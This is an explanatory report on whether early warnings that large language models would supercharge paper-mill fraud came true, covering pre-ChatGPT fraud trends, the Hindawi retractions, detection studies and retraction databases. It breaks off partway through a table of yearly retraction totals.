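# Did early predictions about AI-driven scientific fraud come true?

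## Fake papers before ChatGPT

Scientific fraud is the deliberate invention or falsification of data, text, authorship or peer review in research. It doesn't include honest error or careless work, even when they do as much harm. Much of today's fraud comes from paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell authorship on them. Paper mills had been operating for more than a decade, and their output was rising fast, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Many researchers, editors and journalists then warned that large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and write fluent prose on request, would fill the scientific literature with fakes. Judging whether AI made fraud worse requires knowing how much there would have been without it.

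### How journals publish and retract papers

In peer review, a journal editor sends a submitted manuscript that seems suitable to a few other researchers in the field, who advise the editor to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. This process was never very good at catching fraud. Reviewers work unpaid, and they typically assume that the research is real and do not look for signs of fraud, according to *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*, a Popular Science investigation by an editor at the news site Retraction Watch and two computer scientists who specialise in bogus papers.

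Many journals also have a financial reason to accept papers. They are free to read and charge authors a publication fee, which can run to thousands of dollars, only if they accept the paper. There are more than 50,000 journals, so authors can submit a rejected manuscript to another one. A journal's standing depends heavily on being indexed in a database such as Scopus or Web of Science, which many universities use to decide which publications count.

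When a published paper proves unreliable, through misconduct or error, the journal can retract it by issuing a public notice that readers should no longer rely on it. Outsiders often prompt these retractions. Steven Zielske, a cancer researcher at Wayne State University in Detroit, failed to reproduce a link that a 2018 paper had reported between an obscure molecule and prostate cancer. He then noticed that two of its graphs, supposedly of different cell lines, were identical. He posted his doubts on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and wrote to the editor, and the journal retracted the paper for falsified material. Zielske then read about 150 papers on the same molecule and cancer, and concluded that most looked fake. He contacted several more journals, got little response and gave up.

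His experience is fairly typical. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 107 million works published from 1992 to 2021. It found that retractions of papers from the last decade came a median of about two years after publication, and that journals had retracted only about 0.12% of the papers published in 2021. Journals had corrected only 21.5% of the more than 17,000 publications reported by PubPeer users, according to a 2023 analysis cited in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account of the job.

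### What paper mills sell, and who buys it

Paper mills mainly sell places on the author lists of finished papers, to buyers who may never have met one another. A mill writes the manuscript, often from a template in which only the gene, disease or drug changes, and adds invented or recycled data and images. Some mills also sell citations.

Mills also help get papers accepted. They create fake reviewers who pose as real scientists, and corrupt researchers form rings to approve one another's work. Others pay the editor. A university administrator in Iraq offered a Brazilian journal $500 for each accepted paper, though he later called this a misunderstanding. A George Washington University summary of a January 2024 investigation in the journal *Science* mentions payments of up to $20,000 and a list of more than 50 editors who had signed on with a Chinese mill, Olive Academic.

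The best evidence on how this works at scale comes from *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, in which Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of paper mills in public records. The large journal *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper, so they could test whether some editors accepted later-retracted papers more often than chance would explain. They identified 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, based on retractions, PubPeer complaints and links to one another. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers and 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half had also written papers that the journal retracted.

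Richardson and colleagues also traced an Indian broker, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), which lists on its website the journals where it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One listed journal, about the care of HIV patients, published an article on roasting hazelnuts. Scopus indexed 39 of the listed journals in 2020 and later dropped 13 of them (33%), compared with 0.5% of its journals generally. ARDA replaced the dropped journals on its list with others.

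In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, his own commentary on the study, Richardson (2025) disputes the publishers' usual account that mill papers get past journals' checks unnoticed. He thinks mills have fairly open routes into journals, probably with the knowing help of editors. If he is right, writing the text was never the hard part of publishing a fake paper. AI that writes well would help a mill with a template and a cooperative editor less than one might expect, although it could still help newcomers who have neither.

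The customers are mostly people whose careers depend on a publication count, a pressure unrelated to AI. In Egypt, a candidate for full professor needs at least five publications in two years. Studies in Scopus or Web of Science journals earn extra points and escape further scrutiny, and universities commonly also pay cash for international publications. A physician in Cairo told Popular Science about having to run an entire clinical trial alone for a doctorate, from buying the drug to analysing the data, work that a team would have done in a richer country. Buying a paper avoids that work. In a 2022–2023 survey of medical residents at hospitals in southwest China, cited by Richardson and colleagues, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting others write papers for them, or writing papers for others. *How criminal science publishing gangs damage the genesis of knowledge and technology*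 (Sabel and Seifert, 2021) describes the typical customer as someone who urgently needs scientific output to win promotion.

### Fraud and three things that resemble it

Since LLMs arrived, papers can look suspicious for new reasons. People often call all such papers fraudulent, but four cases need separate names.

- Fraud: someone deliberately invents or falsifies data, text, authorship or peer review. Buying a place on an author list is fraud even if the experiments in the paper took place.
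- Undisclosed AI writing: researchers who did a real study have an LLM draft or polish the text and do not mention it. Many journals require them to say so, but the silence does not make the findings any less true.
- Careless AI use: researchers with a real study paste in AI output that they have not checked, such as a nonsensical diagram or a reference to a work that does not exist.
- Worthless but genuine work: real authors analyse real data and arrive at something of no use to anyone, usually because they needed a publication.

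One published paper on drug delivery contained an AI-generated illustration in which a syringe, an inhaler and some pills had merged into a single object, and a carrier molecule was nearly the size of the lungs. The article looked like the work of a paper mill, but the journal investigated, concluded that it was legitimate and that the scientists had used AI only for the picture, and published a corrected version. Without the investigation, readers could not have known that this was careless AI use rather than fraud, because a mill might have published the same picture. Careless work and fraud can also overlap. For example, a mill may sell authorship of a worthless analysis of genuine public data, and the sale makes it fraud.

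### The Hindawi affair

The largest known case of mill papers in journals was at Hindawi, a publisher of free-to-read journals that the American company Wiley bought in 2021. The mills got their papers in through special issues, themed collections that a journal publishes alongside its regular papers. Guest editors manage these instead of the journal's regular editors, and a careless or corrupt guest editor can let in many fakes.

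In September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, Hindawi decided to retract 511 papers across 16 journals after a months-long investigation. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reported that the evidence came from the peer review: reviews with duplicated text, a few people who had done a large number of reviews, and reviewers who had responded extremely quickly. The following spring Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, removed more than 50 journals from its index, including 19 of Hindawi's. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Addressing paper mills and a way forward for journal security* (2023), a guest post giving Wiley's side, attributed the removal of the Hindawi journals directly to paper mills.

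Hindawi's retractions then rose into the thousands. *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023), by the scientific fraud specialist Elisabeth Bik in Science Integrity Digest, counts an average of 26 retractions a year from 2009 to 2019, 351 in 2022, and 3,936 in 2023 by August. By December, the 2023 total had passed 8,000, more than all publishers together had retracted in any earlier year, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Wiley expected to lose $35–40 million in revenue that financial year and announced that it would drop the Hindawi name. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), a comparison of retraction records, puts the final count at 11,486.

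Some of the papers Bik read were very bad. One described the treatment of acne in patients aged 40 to 79, placed the acne on the lower leg, and cited a paper about measuring skull-base tumours. Another listed "XXX Hospital" as the place where newborn babies were recruited. The *Journal of Nanomaterials* had published papers that didn't contain the letters "nano". These papers didn't need fluent AI-generated text to pass peer review, since apparently nobody had read them critically.

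All the retracted papers she checked carried the same notice from Hindawi. It listed six possible signs of manipulation, including irrelevant citations, incoherent text and tampering with peer review, but did not specify which applied to each paper. Hindawi added that it had not investigated whether the authors knew about the manipulation. The retractions are therefore strong evidence of fraud in the publishing process, but weaker evidence against any one author.

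Retractions peaked in 2023, but nearly all of the retracted papers were written too early to have involved ChatGPT. The first 511 were under investigation before ChatGPT existed, and in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, James Heathers, who writes as jamesclaims, points to public reports of obvious mill activity at Hindawi journals from before August 2022. Bik's worst examples are papers from 2022. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, a review of 335 retracted papers about AI from various publishers, 82% of them in special issues, found the same delay, with publication peaking in 2022 and retraction in 2023. A few papers that Hindawi accepted in early 2023 may have been written with a chatbot's help, but most of the scandal involved older tools, namely templates and rewording software.

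### How fast fraud was growing without AI

Hindawi is only one publisher. Judging the literature as a whole requires a no-AI trend, meaning the growth in fraud expected if LLMs had never been released. The usual source for this trend is the last part of the study by Richardson and colleagues. They merged dozens of experts' lists of likely paper-mill products into one collection of 32,786 papers. Experts typically find such papers through similarities that independent studies should not share, such as the same image. For comparison, the team used 47,387 retraction records from the Retraction Watch database, 105,325 articles with PubPeer comments, and the total number of journal and conference papers per year. They gathered the data in early 2024. Each series grew roughly exponentially, forming a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the team extended these lines from 2020 to 2030.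 The slopes are therefore based on papers from before ChatGPT, so they can serve as a no-AI trend.

The number of suspected paper-mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers, 3.6 years for papers with PubPeer comments, and 15 years for all papers. *Scale and Resilience in Organizations Enabling Systematic Scientific Fraud*, a conference abstract on the same work by Richardson, Hong and colleagues, gives a doubling time for mill papers of less than two years.

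If paper mill output had kept doubling every 18 months, mills would have put out about five times as many papers in May 2026 as in November 2022 without any help from AI (over 42 months, 2^(42/18) ≈ 5). By November 2026 the factor would be 6.3. The other series give much smaller factors for the same 42 months.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth, November 2022 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 5.0 times |
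| Suspected mill papers, slower estimate | 2 years | 3.4 times |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 2.1 times |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 2.0 times |
| All papers | 15 years | 1.2 times |

A fivefold rise in fake papers since ChatGPT would therefore not be evidence that AI had any effect.

The 18-month doubling time may not show how fast fraud itself grew, because the collection includes only papers that somebody caught. That number grows if mills produce more or if detection improves. If true output and the share of it that experts caught each doubled every three years, the count of suspected papers would double every 18 months, just as observed. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that changes in detection effort may produce spurious trends, and even that fraud on this scale may always have existed and only now become visible. Richardson adds that the collection has definite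 biases across fields and time, and that there is still no standard definition of a paper mill.

Nobody knows the true number of mill papers either. Luís Amaral, the senior member of the team, and his colleagues estimate that there may be 100 times as many as they identified, Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times*. That would be about three million. Other specialists suggest several hundred thousand.

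Such growth also has to slow at some point, with or without AI, though nobody can predict when. Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies makes software for detecting fakes, estimated that as many as 2% of the papers published in 2022 came from mills. At the growth rate in the table, that share would have reached about 8.6% by May 2026, which is conceivable, but it would reach 100% by the early 2030s.

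Venturini and colleagues found slower growth when they measured retractions. They divided the number of retracted papers from each year by the number of papers published that year, to account for the growth of science. This retraction rate doubled every 5.6 years across papers from 1992 to 2021. At that pace, the rate would rise by about half over the 42 months, and the number of retracted papers by about 80%, because the total number of papers also grew. Retractions miss most fraud and include honest errors, so this figure is probably too low for mill output. The estimate based on an 18-month doubling is probably too high. A fair estimate of the trend without AI is somewhere between a doubling and a fivefold increase over the period, and any claim that AI had an effect should state which baseline it uses.

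### A screening of 2.6 million cancer papers

Lists of caught papers have the weakness that people look harder in some years than in others. One way round it is to apply the same test to every paper from every year. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, did so for cancer research, a field that mills favour, and published the results in the medical journal *BMJ*. (Jennifer Byrne is also an author of the Richardson study, so the two are not wholly independent.)

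They used BERT, an older type of language model that sorts text but does not write it. They trained it on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as mill products and 2,202 that were presumed genuine. The model scored how closely each sentence resembled the mill papers and flagged a paper based on its average score. It caught 87% of the mill products both in held-back papers from the first set and in new papers from lists by image experts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine papers in the first test and 1% in the second.

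The team then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal), the share exceeded 10% in 2022.

A flag means that a paper statistically resembles paper-mill work, and many flags are wrong. If 10% of cancer papers come from mills, as Scancar and colleagues assume, then out of 1,000 papers the model would catch 87 of the 100 fakes and, at its 4% error rate, wrongly flag 36 of the 900 genuine papers. About 30% of all flags would be false, or nearly 80,000 of the 261,245. The error rate also makes the figures for the earliest years doubtful, because a model that wrongly flags 1% or more of genuine papers would flag at least 1% of the literature even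 if there were no mills.

A harder problem is how the team chose the genuine papers. To keep undetected fakes out of the training set, they took genuine papers from four elite journals, from Sweden, Norway and Finland, and from highly cited Taiwanese work. Only 5% came from mainland China, all from the elite journals, while most of the mill papers were Chinese. The model may therefore have partly learned to recognise ordinary Chinese cancer research, and it flagged 36% of Chinese papers against 2% of American ones. Scancar and colleagues argue against bias by pointing out that 90% of the fakes the model missed were Chinese. But this is weak evidence, because by their own figures roughly nine in ten of the mill papers in the test were Chinese, so we would expect about the same share among the misses. The true error rate on everyday Chinese papers remains unknown.

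The growth in flagged papers is more robust than the total, and most of it came before ChatGPT. The number of flagged papers rose exponentially from 1999 to 2022, then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Doubling every 18 months would have multiplied it by 2.5 over those two years. Scancar and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the change. Publishers may have begun to act against paper mills, as Wiley did at Hindawi. PubMed, the database the papers came from, lists the most recent ones late. Or the mills may have turned to AI and dropped the old templates, in which case a model trained on those templates would miss the new fakes.

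## What was predicted, and how to turn it into claims that can be checked

The first warnings about ChatGPT and fake papers came within about two weeks of its release on 30 November 2022. In *AI et al.*, an opinion article submitted to *ACS Energy Letters* on 13 December, Grimaldi and Ehrler (2023) wrote that paper mills "could become supercharged" and that the problem "will likely get worse if AI joins the fray". Two days later, in *AI paper mills and image generation require a co-ordinated response*, Lawrence and Alam (2022) described "a rapidly accelerating race" between mills and publishers, with both sides using AI. Lawrence was managing director of the publisher F1000, and Alam directed publishing ethics at Taylor & Francis.

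Many more warnings followed over the next 15 months, and most of them ran several predictions together. Four need separating, because one can come true while another fails:

- The volume claim: AI would make fake papers multiply faster than they already were.
- The detection claim: reviewers and software would no longer be able to tell fake papers from real ones.
- The data claim: AI would supply convincing invented data and images, not only text.
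- The defence claim: fake papers would overwhelm peer review and publishers' screening.

Grimaldi and Ehrler thought AI could raise the output of paper mills, which is the volume claim, and make detecting fakes "more time-consuming", which is part of the defence claim. Predicting that detection will take longer is much weaker than predicting that it will fail.

### What the forecasters expected

In September 2023, Kendall and Teixeira da Silva made the most explicit predictions in *Risks of abuse of large language models, like ChatGPT, in scientific publishing*. On volume, they argued that a mill using an LLM could produce a paper in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, and would not need to employ writers. A subscription to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, cost $20 a month, so selling one authorship could pay for years of use. They concluded that "we can expect to see more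 paper mills emerge", some perhaps run by one person, and warned of "industrialized scientific fraud".

This argument works only if writing limits a mill's output, which is doubtful if Richardson is right about cooperative editors. Kendall and Teixeira da Silva partly allowed for this by predicting that some ambitious authors would produce "masses" of AI-written papers and easily publish them in predatory journals, which take fees and do little real review, or in indexed journals with poor screening. Fakes could therefore multiply without much effect on counts that cover only the better journals.

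Others put the volume claim more loosely. *How generative AI could disrupt scientific publishing* (Conroy, 2023), a *Nature* feature published that October, reported publishers' worry about "possibly a flood of AI-assisted fakes". A spokesperson for *Science* told Conroy that LLMs could worsen the paper-mill problem. In *Using Generative AI for Literature Searches and Scholarly Writing*, the mathematicians Schmidt and Meir (2023) wrote that AI contamination of the literature was "not only a threat, but already a reality". Their evidence included at least 35 papers and preprints in which PubPeer users had found leftover chatbot phrases. Those phrases show careless AI use, but they don't show that anyone made up the research.

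Kendall and Teixeira da Silva wrote that detection "will become more difficult as LLM tools develop". They expected an arms race like the one over plagiarism. A paper mill could also have an LLM rewrite one paper several times, and editors might not recognise the versions as copies.

The claim about data predates ChatGPT. In 2022, Chemistry World's *AI-generated images could make it almost impossible to detect fake papers* reported that the fraud specialist Elisabeth Bik thought people were already publishing deepfake images. She suspected that AI had generated the images in more than 600 fabricated studies she had helped uncover. *Preventative studies should begin now for detecting AI-generated microscopy images*, an essay from July 2023, was more cautious, urging work on detection before "potential misconduct materializes and becomes widespread".

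Reused images have been one of the best clues to fraud, but a generator that makes a new image for every paper leaves no duplicate to find. Christopher put the share of biomedical papers with inappropriately duplicated images at 4–6% or more in *Image Integrity screening in biomedical research publication*, a set of slides apparently from 2023.

Forecasters disagreed about whether asking authors for raw data would help against fraud. Lawrence and Alam thought open data "make it harder to fabricate data and conclusions". *AI makes fraud scaleable*, an undated essay on the University of Kent's website, predicted that generative AI would make requests for full datasets "of little use" because it could produce endless plausible data. Who is right depends on how convincing the invented data are and whether anyone examines them.

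Kendall and Teixeira da Silva worded the defence claim most strongly. They expected that, without rigorous controls, databases such as Scopus and PubMed would "become awash" with papers containing ChatGPT's text. They also noted that an author whose fake is rejected rarely faces a penalty and can send it to a less careful journal. Better screening at one journal cannot fix this weakness. Daniel Hook, head of the research-analytics firm Digital Science, told Conroy that publishers were "quite right to be scared". But her feature describes a defence that does not depend on recognising AI text. EMBO Press, a German publisher, requires verifiable institutional email addresses, and its staff meet authors and reviewers on video calls.

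Two predictions fit none of the four claims. Michael Eisen, then editor-in-chief of the journal *eLife*, imagined readers using AI to query a study's experiments and data directly and get an account suited to their needs. He told Conroy it was "only a matter of time before we stop using single narratives" to present results. He gave no date, so the prediction can never be proved wrong.

The other came from Gray (2024), in *ChatGPT "contamination"*, a librarian's study of words that LLMs overuse. In March 2024, Gray wrote that the same analysis a year later would probably show "a dramatic and ongoing rise" through 2024 and into 2025. This forecast specifies a measure, a period and a baseline, but not the size of the rise. It was also fairly safe, because incomplete data for 2024 already showed an increase. But it concerns LLM-assisted writing rather than fraud, and most people who polish a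 text with an LLM may have done real research. Gray also hoped that nonsensical references would not survive into most published papers.

### ChatGPT's abstracts

Much of the alarm in early 2023 drew on one small experiment, reported in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023). The team took 50 abstracts from five leading medical journals and had ChatGPT write a new one for each title. ChatGPT could not read the papers, so it invented the results. Four team members then judged 25 abstracts each, knowing that some were generated but not which ones.

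The reviewers recognised 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and mistook 7 of the 50 real ones (14%) for generated ones. They said the task was surprisingly difficult. ChatGPT had invented plausible numbers of patients, large for common diseases and small for rare ones. On a logarithmic scale, these numbers had a correlation of 0.76 with those in the real abstracts. ChatGPT was worse at formatting, and only 8 of its abstracts used the right headings for the journal.

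Software gave mixed results. A professional plagiarism checker gave the generated abstracts a median similarity score of 27 out of 100, compared with 100 for the real ones, because ChatGPT had written new text rather than copying. A free detector built for GPT-2, an older model, did better than the human judges. At its best setting, it caught 86% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 6% of the real ones. But the team chose that setting using the same 100 abstracts, so the detector would probably do worse on others.

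Gao and colleagues warned that ChatGPT "could be used by organizations such as paper mills to entirely falsify research", but Gao was fairly optimistic about catching such fraud. In a 2023 Northwestern University press release, *When ChatGPT writes scientific abstracts, can it fool study reviewers?*, she called the detector "pretty good" and suggested that journals use one to screen submissions. By contrast, *AI-generated research paper fabrication and plagiarism in the scientific community*, published that March, listed a lack of detection technology among the reasons for concern.

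The team noted that the test probably understated what ChatGPT could do, since they used its first answers and the judges were on their guard. Ordinary readers would also have a harder task if generated abstracts were rare. If 2% of 1,000 abstracts were generated, a reader with the judges' error rates would catch about 14 of the 20 but would also accuse about 137 of the 980 real ones, so fewer than one accusation in ten would be right.

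However, the experiment leaves two large gaps in the evidence for the detection claim. It included no fake abstracts written by people, so it cannot show that ChatGPT's fakes were harder to spot than those that paper mills already sold. The judges also had to identify who wrote each abstract rather than whether the research happened. In this test, ChatGPT's abstracts were all fake and the human-written ones all described real research, but in a real journal an honest scientist may use an LLM to write an abstract, and a mill may still use a human writer.

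*Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* later found a wider gap in quality. Eight experts rated abstracts for 30 basic-research papers without knowing which ones were generated. Although a program built on ChatGPT wrote its abstracts from the full text of each paper, they averaged 4.72 out of 10, compared with 8.09 for the originals. The difference was minimal when the abstracts had four subheadings. Most of the journals in Gao's test use such headings, which may help explain why their abstracts were easy to imitate.

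### A whole invented article

Májovský, Černý and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Generate Fraudulent but Authentic-Looking Scientific Medical Articles*, had ChatGPT write a complete paper rather than just an abstract. The paper reported an invented clinical trial of deep brain stimulation for depression that other treatments had failed to relieve. A neurosurgeon on the team produced it in about an hour. He gave only general instructions, such as to lengthen a section, and did not correct the medical content. The paper had 1,992 words, with tables, data for a chart and 17 references.

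Three specialists on the team reviewed it. The neurosurgeon was impressed by its authenticity, but found it short and noticed it had no ethics approval number or trial registration. The statistician thought the methods suited the study, but found that the averages in a table differed from those in the text. The psychiatrist said the trial "could be considered groundbreaking", because the largest similar studies had only 25 patients and no placebo group. He also found that the trial never defined the kind of depression it was treating and did not properly assess side effects.

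The references were the weakest part. Eight of the 17 were flawed: four cited works that did not exist, two did not fit the context, one was a duplicate and one had a wrong identifier. Two AI detectors gave inconclusive results: one put the probability that a machine had written the article at 48%, and the other returned "unclear".

Májovský and colleagues called the article highly convincing but wrote that it would need expert review and improvements before submission. All three specialists knew it was fake, so the study does not show whether an unsuspecting reviewer would have accepted it. A paper mill would also be unlikely to sell a groundbreaking trial, because its customers need a publication that nobody looks at closely. The team knew of no specific evidence that anyone had yet used ChatGPT for scientific fraud.

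### An invented set of patients

In November 2023 Andrea Taloni and two colleagues reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that GPT-4 could also invent the data. Hanson describes in *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge* how they had it create patient records comparing two types of cornea transplant. The records favoured one operation, as they had specified, and Taloni called the result "scary".

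The data did not stand up to specialists. At *Nature*'s request, the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu examined them and found patients whose names did not match their sex, and no link between eyesight before and after surgery. Wjst, in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, obtained the same dataset and counted seven flaws with what he called a quick and dirty script. No values were missing, which never happens in a real trial. Too many patients were exactly 17 years old, and surgeons had apparently done planned operations at weekends. (Wjst would not have expected a close link between eyesight before and after surgery, so the experts did not fully agree on what a fake looks like.)

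He was arguing against a *Nature* news story that said AI would make it "very easy for any researcher" to invent measurements on patients who do not exist. Wjst showed that inventing credible data is harder than the story claimed. However, easy checks catch fakes only if someone runs them, and Wilkinson told Hanson that most journals do no forensic analysis of data. Taloni added that a determined faker would keep trying and could have the model correct each flaw.

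None of these experiments submitted a fake to a journal, and none compared AI-generated fakes with the ones people were already making. They are good evidence of what the models could do in 2023, but little evidence of how often people would use them to fake research.

### The continuity view

Some researchers expected much less change. On this continuity view, career incentives drive fraud, and AI changes the tools more than the scale. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan took this view in January 2023, saying that solutions should focus on "perverse incentives", such as universities counting papers when they hire and promote, rather than on the chatbot. His comments appeared in Scientific American's *Research Summaries Written by AI Fool Scientists*, a reprinted *Nature* story about Gao's experiment. In the same story, Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford,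 said she was "very worried" that experts could no longer tell what was true.

Narayanan also made a reassuring prediction that people can check. He thought it "unlikely that any serious scientist will use ChatGPT to generate abstracts", because it couldn't write an accurate and compelling one. That prediction would be wrong if many serious scientists did so, but his point about incentives could still hold.

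Wilkinson was calm for a different reason. He thought that "low-skill fabricators" commit most data fraud, and that people who don't know what real data look like wouldn't know what to ask the model for. Every GPT dataset he had looked at by then "would fall down under even modest scrutiny". He worried more about existing fraud. One journal editor, who requested the data behind clinical trials submitted to him, had estimated that about one in four of those trials had critical flaws because of false data.

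But the missing skill can be built into the tool. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, later found that customised versions of ChatGPT could produce datasets that passed forensic analysis. Wilkinson was judging the models of 2023, and he acknowledged fears that they would improve.

Other writers took a middle position. *Open Science and Software Assistance* (Ballester, 2023), a commentary on Májovský's fake article, argued that fraudulent or inaccurate work thrives, whatever tools people use, because science lacks reproducibility and visibility. *Evaluating the Feasibility of ChatGPT in Healthcare* concluded that none of the misuses it examined was exclusive to ChatGPT, but that ChatGPT could speed them up to an impressive degree.

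The continuity view implies that the number of fake papers should roughly follow the trend expected without AI, which need not be flat, even as paper mills adopt LLMs. Under the volume claim, the number should rise above that trend. Evidence that mills use AI heavily would not by itself show which prediction is right.

### "Could" and "will"

Most of the warnings are about what "could" happen. Such a claim is true if the misuse is possible, so a single case proves it, even if the misuse stays rare. A claim that something "will" happen can turn out false, but only if it is clear what would count as failure.

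| Forecast | Date | Wording | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimaldi and Ehrler | December 2022 | "could", once "will likely" | Volume, defence |
| Lawrence and Alam | December 2022 | "already" | Defence |
| Narayanan, in Scientific American | January 2023 | "unlikely" | Honest use of ChatGPT; continuity view |
| Gao and colleagues | April 2023 | "could" | Volume, data |
| *Preventative studies should begin now for detecting AI-generated microscopy images* | July 2023 | "could" | Data |
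| Kendall and Teixeira da Silva | September 2023 | "will" on easier fraud and harder detection; often "may" or "could" elsewhere | All four claims |
| Publishers' worries in Conroy | October 2023 | "might", "could" | Volume |
| Eisen, in Conroy | October 2023 | "only a matter of time" | New forms of publication |
| Gray | March 2024 | "likely" | LLM-assisted writing |

Only Gray gave a period to check, and nobody in the table gave a probability. Readers may have taken "could" to mean anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty.

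Kendall and Teixeira da Silva's "awash" prediction is also hard to check because it applies only "absent rigorous control measures". If publishers tighten their checks and the flood does not come, the forecast has not failed, and the warning may have helped to prevent the flood. If the flood comes anyway, the forecasters can say that the checks were not rigorous enough. Anyone grading a conditional forecast has to decide beforehand what would satisfy the condition.

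### Making one warning checkable

Grimaldi and Ehrler predicted that the problem "will likely get worse". This was almost certain to come true, because the problem was already getting worse before ChatGPT existed. To be checkable, the prediction needs a measure of the problem, a date, and an amount by which the problem would exceed the trend expected without AI.

"The problem" could mean the number of fake papers, their share of the literature or the time editors spend on them. One possible measure, which Richardson and colleagues used for their trend, is the number of published papers that experts list as suspected paper mill products. Experts have had longer to catch older papers, so a fair count includes only papers they flagged within 12 months of publication.

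The years could be 2022 and 2025. Nearly all papers published in 2022 were written before ChatGPT, and by the end of 2026 every paper from 2025 will have been out for at least 12 months.

The comparison follows from the doubling times. Over three years, a count that doubles every 18 months grows by a factor of 2^(3/1.5) = 4. With the slower estimate of two years, the factor is 2^(3/2) ≈ 2.8. Without any help from AI, then, the count should be between about three and four times as high in 2025 as in 2022. (This assumes that the 12-month counts grow at the same pace as the full lists did.)

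A forecaster who thinks AI will make a clear difference needs to predict more than the fourfold rise that the faster trend would give. A sixfold rise would be 50% more than that trend. The forecast then reads: "Among papers published in 2025, experts will flag at least six times as many suspected mill products as among papers published in 2022, counting only the first 12 months after publication." If experts flagged five times as many, the forecast would be wrong, although the result would still suggest some growth beyond the trend. Three times as many would be no evidence for the volume claim.

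Whether a prediction appears correct can depend on the measure used. For example, retractions reached a record in 2023, while the number of cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues flagged fell slightly. Choosing several measures before seeing the results is safer.

Even a sixfold rise would not prove that AI was the cause, since detection might have improved. A forecaster who blames AI should also predict where the extra fakes will appear, for example among papers with traces of LLM writing. Honest authors use LLMs too, so the fakes have to be compared with genuine papers from the same field and year.

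The other claims need different measures, and each has its own comparison.

| Claim | What to measure | Comparison without AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Fake papers published per year | The no-AI trend for the same measure | Growth at or below the trend |
| Detection | Share of fakes caught, at a stated rate of false alarms | Fakes written by people | Reviewers or software catch AI's fakes as often |
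| Data | Invented data and images in published papers that pass forensic checks | Data and images faked by hand | Few cases, or the same checks still catch them |
| Defence | Share of submitted fakes that reach publication | The share before ChatGPT | The share stays level or falls |

The defence claim is the hardest to measure, because calculating the share of fakes that get through requires an estimate of how many nobody caught. Publishers can count the fakes they reject, but that number rises both when more fakes arrive and when screening improves. A publisher that rejects twice as many as before may be letting through more than ever, or almost none.

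## Checking the retraction records

If the volume claim is right and AI has made fake papers multiply faster, retractions should eventually show it. They are a natural first measure because journals announce them publicly and several databases count them. But a retraction usually comes long after publication, and the number of retractions depends on how hard publishers look for fraud as well as on how much there is.

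### Three databases

The best-known record of retractions is the Retraction Watch Database, which the news site Retraction Watch launched in 2015. Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly works, acquired it in 2023 and made the data free. The database's compilers search PubMed, Web of Science and publishers' websites, and run daily searches for words such as "withdrawn", according to *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions*. They review each entry by hand. The database also includes some corrections, reinstated papers and expressions of concern (an editor's warning that a paper may be unreliable), so it has somewhat more entries than retracted papers.

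The compilers give most entries several reasons, chosen from a list of 111 codes. They rely heavily but not entirely on the journal's notice. Retraction Watch applies its "Paper Mill" code when a journal, publisher or institution attributes the paper to a mill, when the paper is on a list of mill products, or when Retraction Watch itself has found several signs of a mill. Many notices give little information. The worst case in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* is IEEE, an engineering society that mostly retracts conference papers. Of its 10,094 retractions, 9,526 carry a code for notices with little or no information.

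RetractBASE, a database hosted by the Spanish National Research Council, has more than 130,000 records from 2000 onwards. That is about twice as many as Retraction Watch, mainly because RetractBASE stores a retracted paper and its retraction notice as separate records. For example, its 2,191 records for *PLOS ONE* consist of 1,095 papers and 1,096 notices. RetractBASE combines Retraction Watch's data with Google Scholar, PubMed and other sources. It sorts the reasons for retraction into 11 categories using PubPeer comments and Retraction Watch's codes, so its figures on reasons are not independent of Retraction Watch's.

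A third database, Amend, collects notices directly from journals' websites. It covers papers in English and leaves out conference abstracts. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used it to count retractions by year and topic.

### Yearly totals

Sources give two figures for retractions in 2023, the record year. Nature's *More than 10,000 research papers were retracted in 2023* (2023) appeared that December and reported only that the number had passed 10,000. At the end of the month, Retraction Watch (2023) wrote that it had not yet entered all of the year's retractions. The later figure, 13,161, comes from testimony that Retraction Watch's managing editor, Kate Travis, gave to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026) reproduces it with her totals for other years. The two figures are consistent,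 since the first was a minimum and the second came after the compilers had caught up.

| Year of retraction | Retraction Watch | Amend | RetractBASE (notices) |
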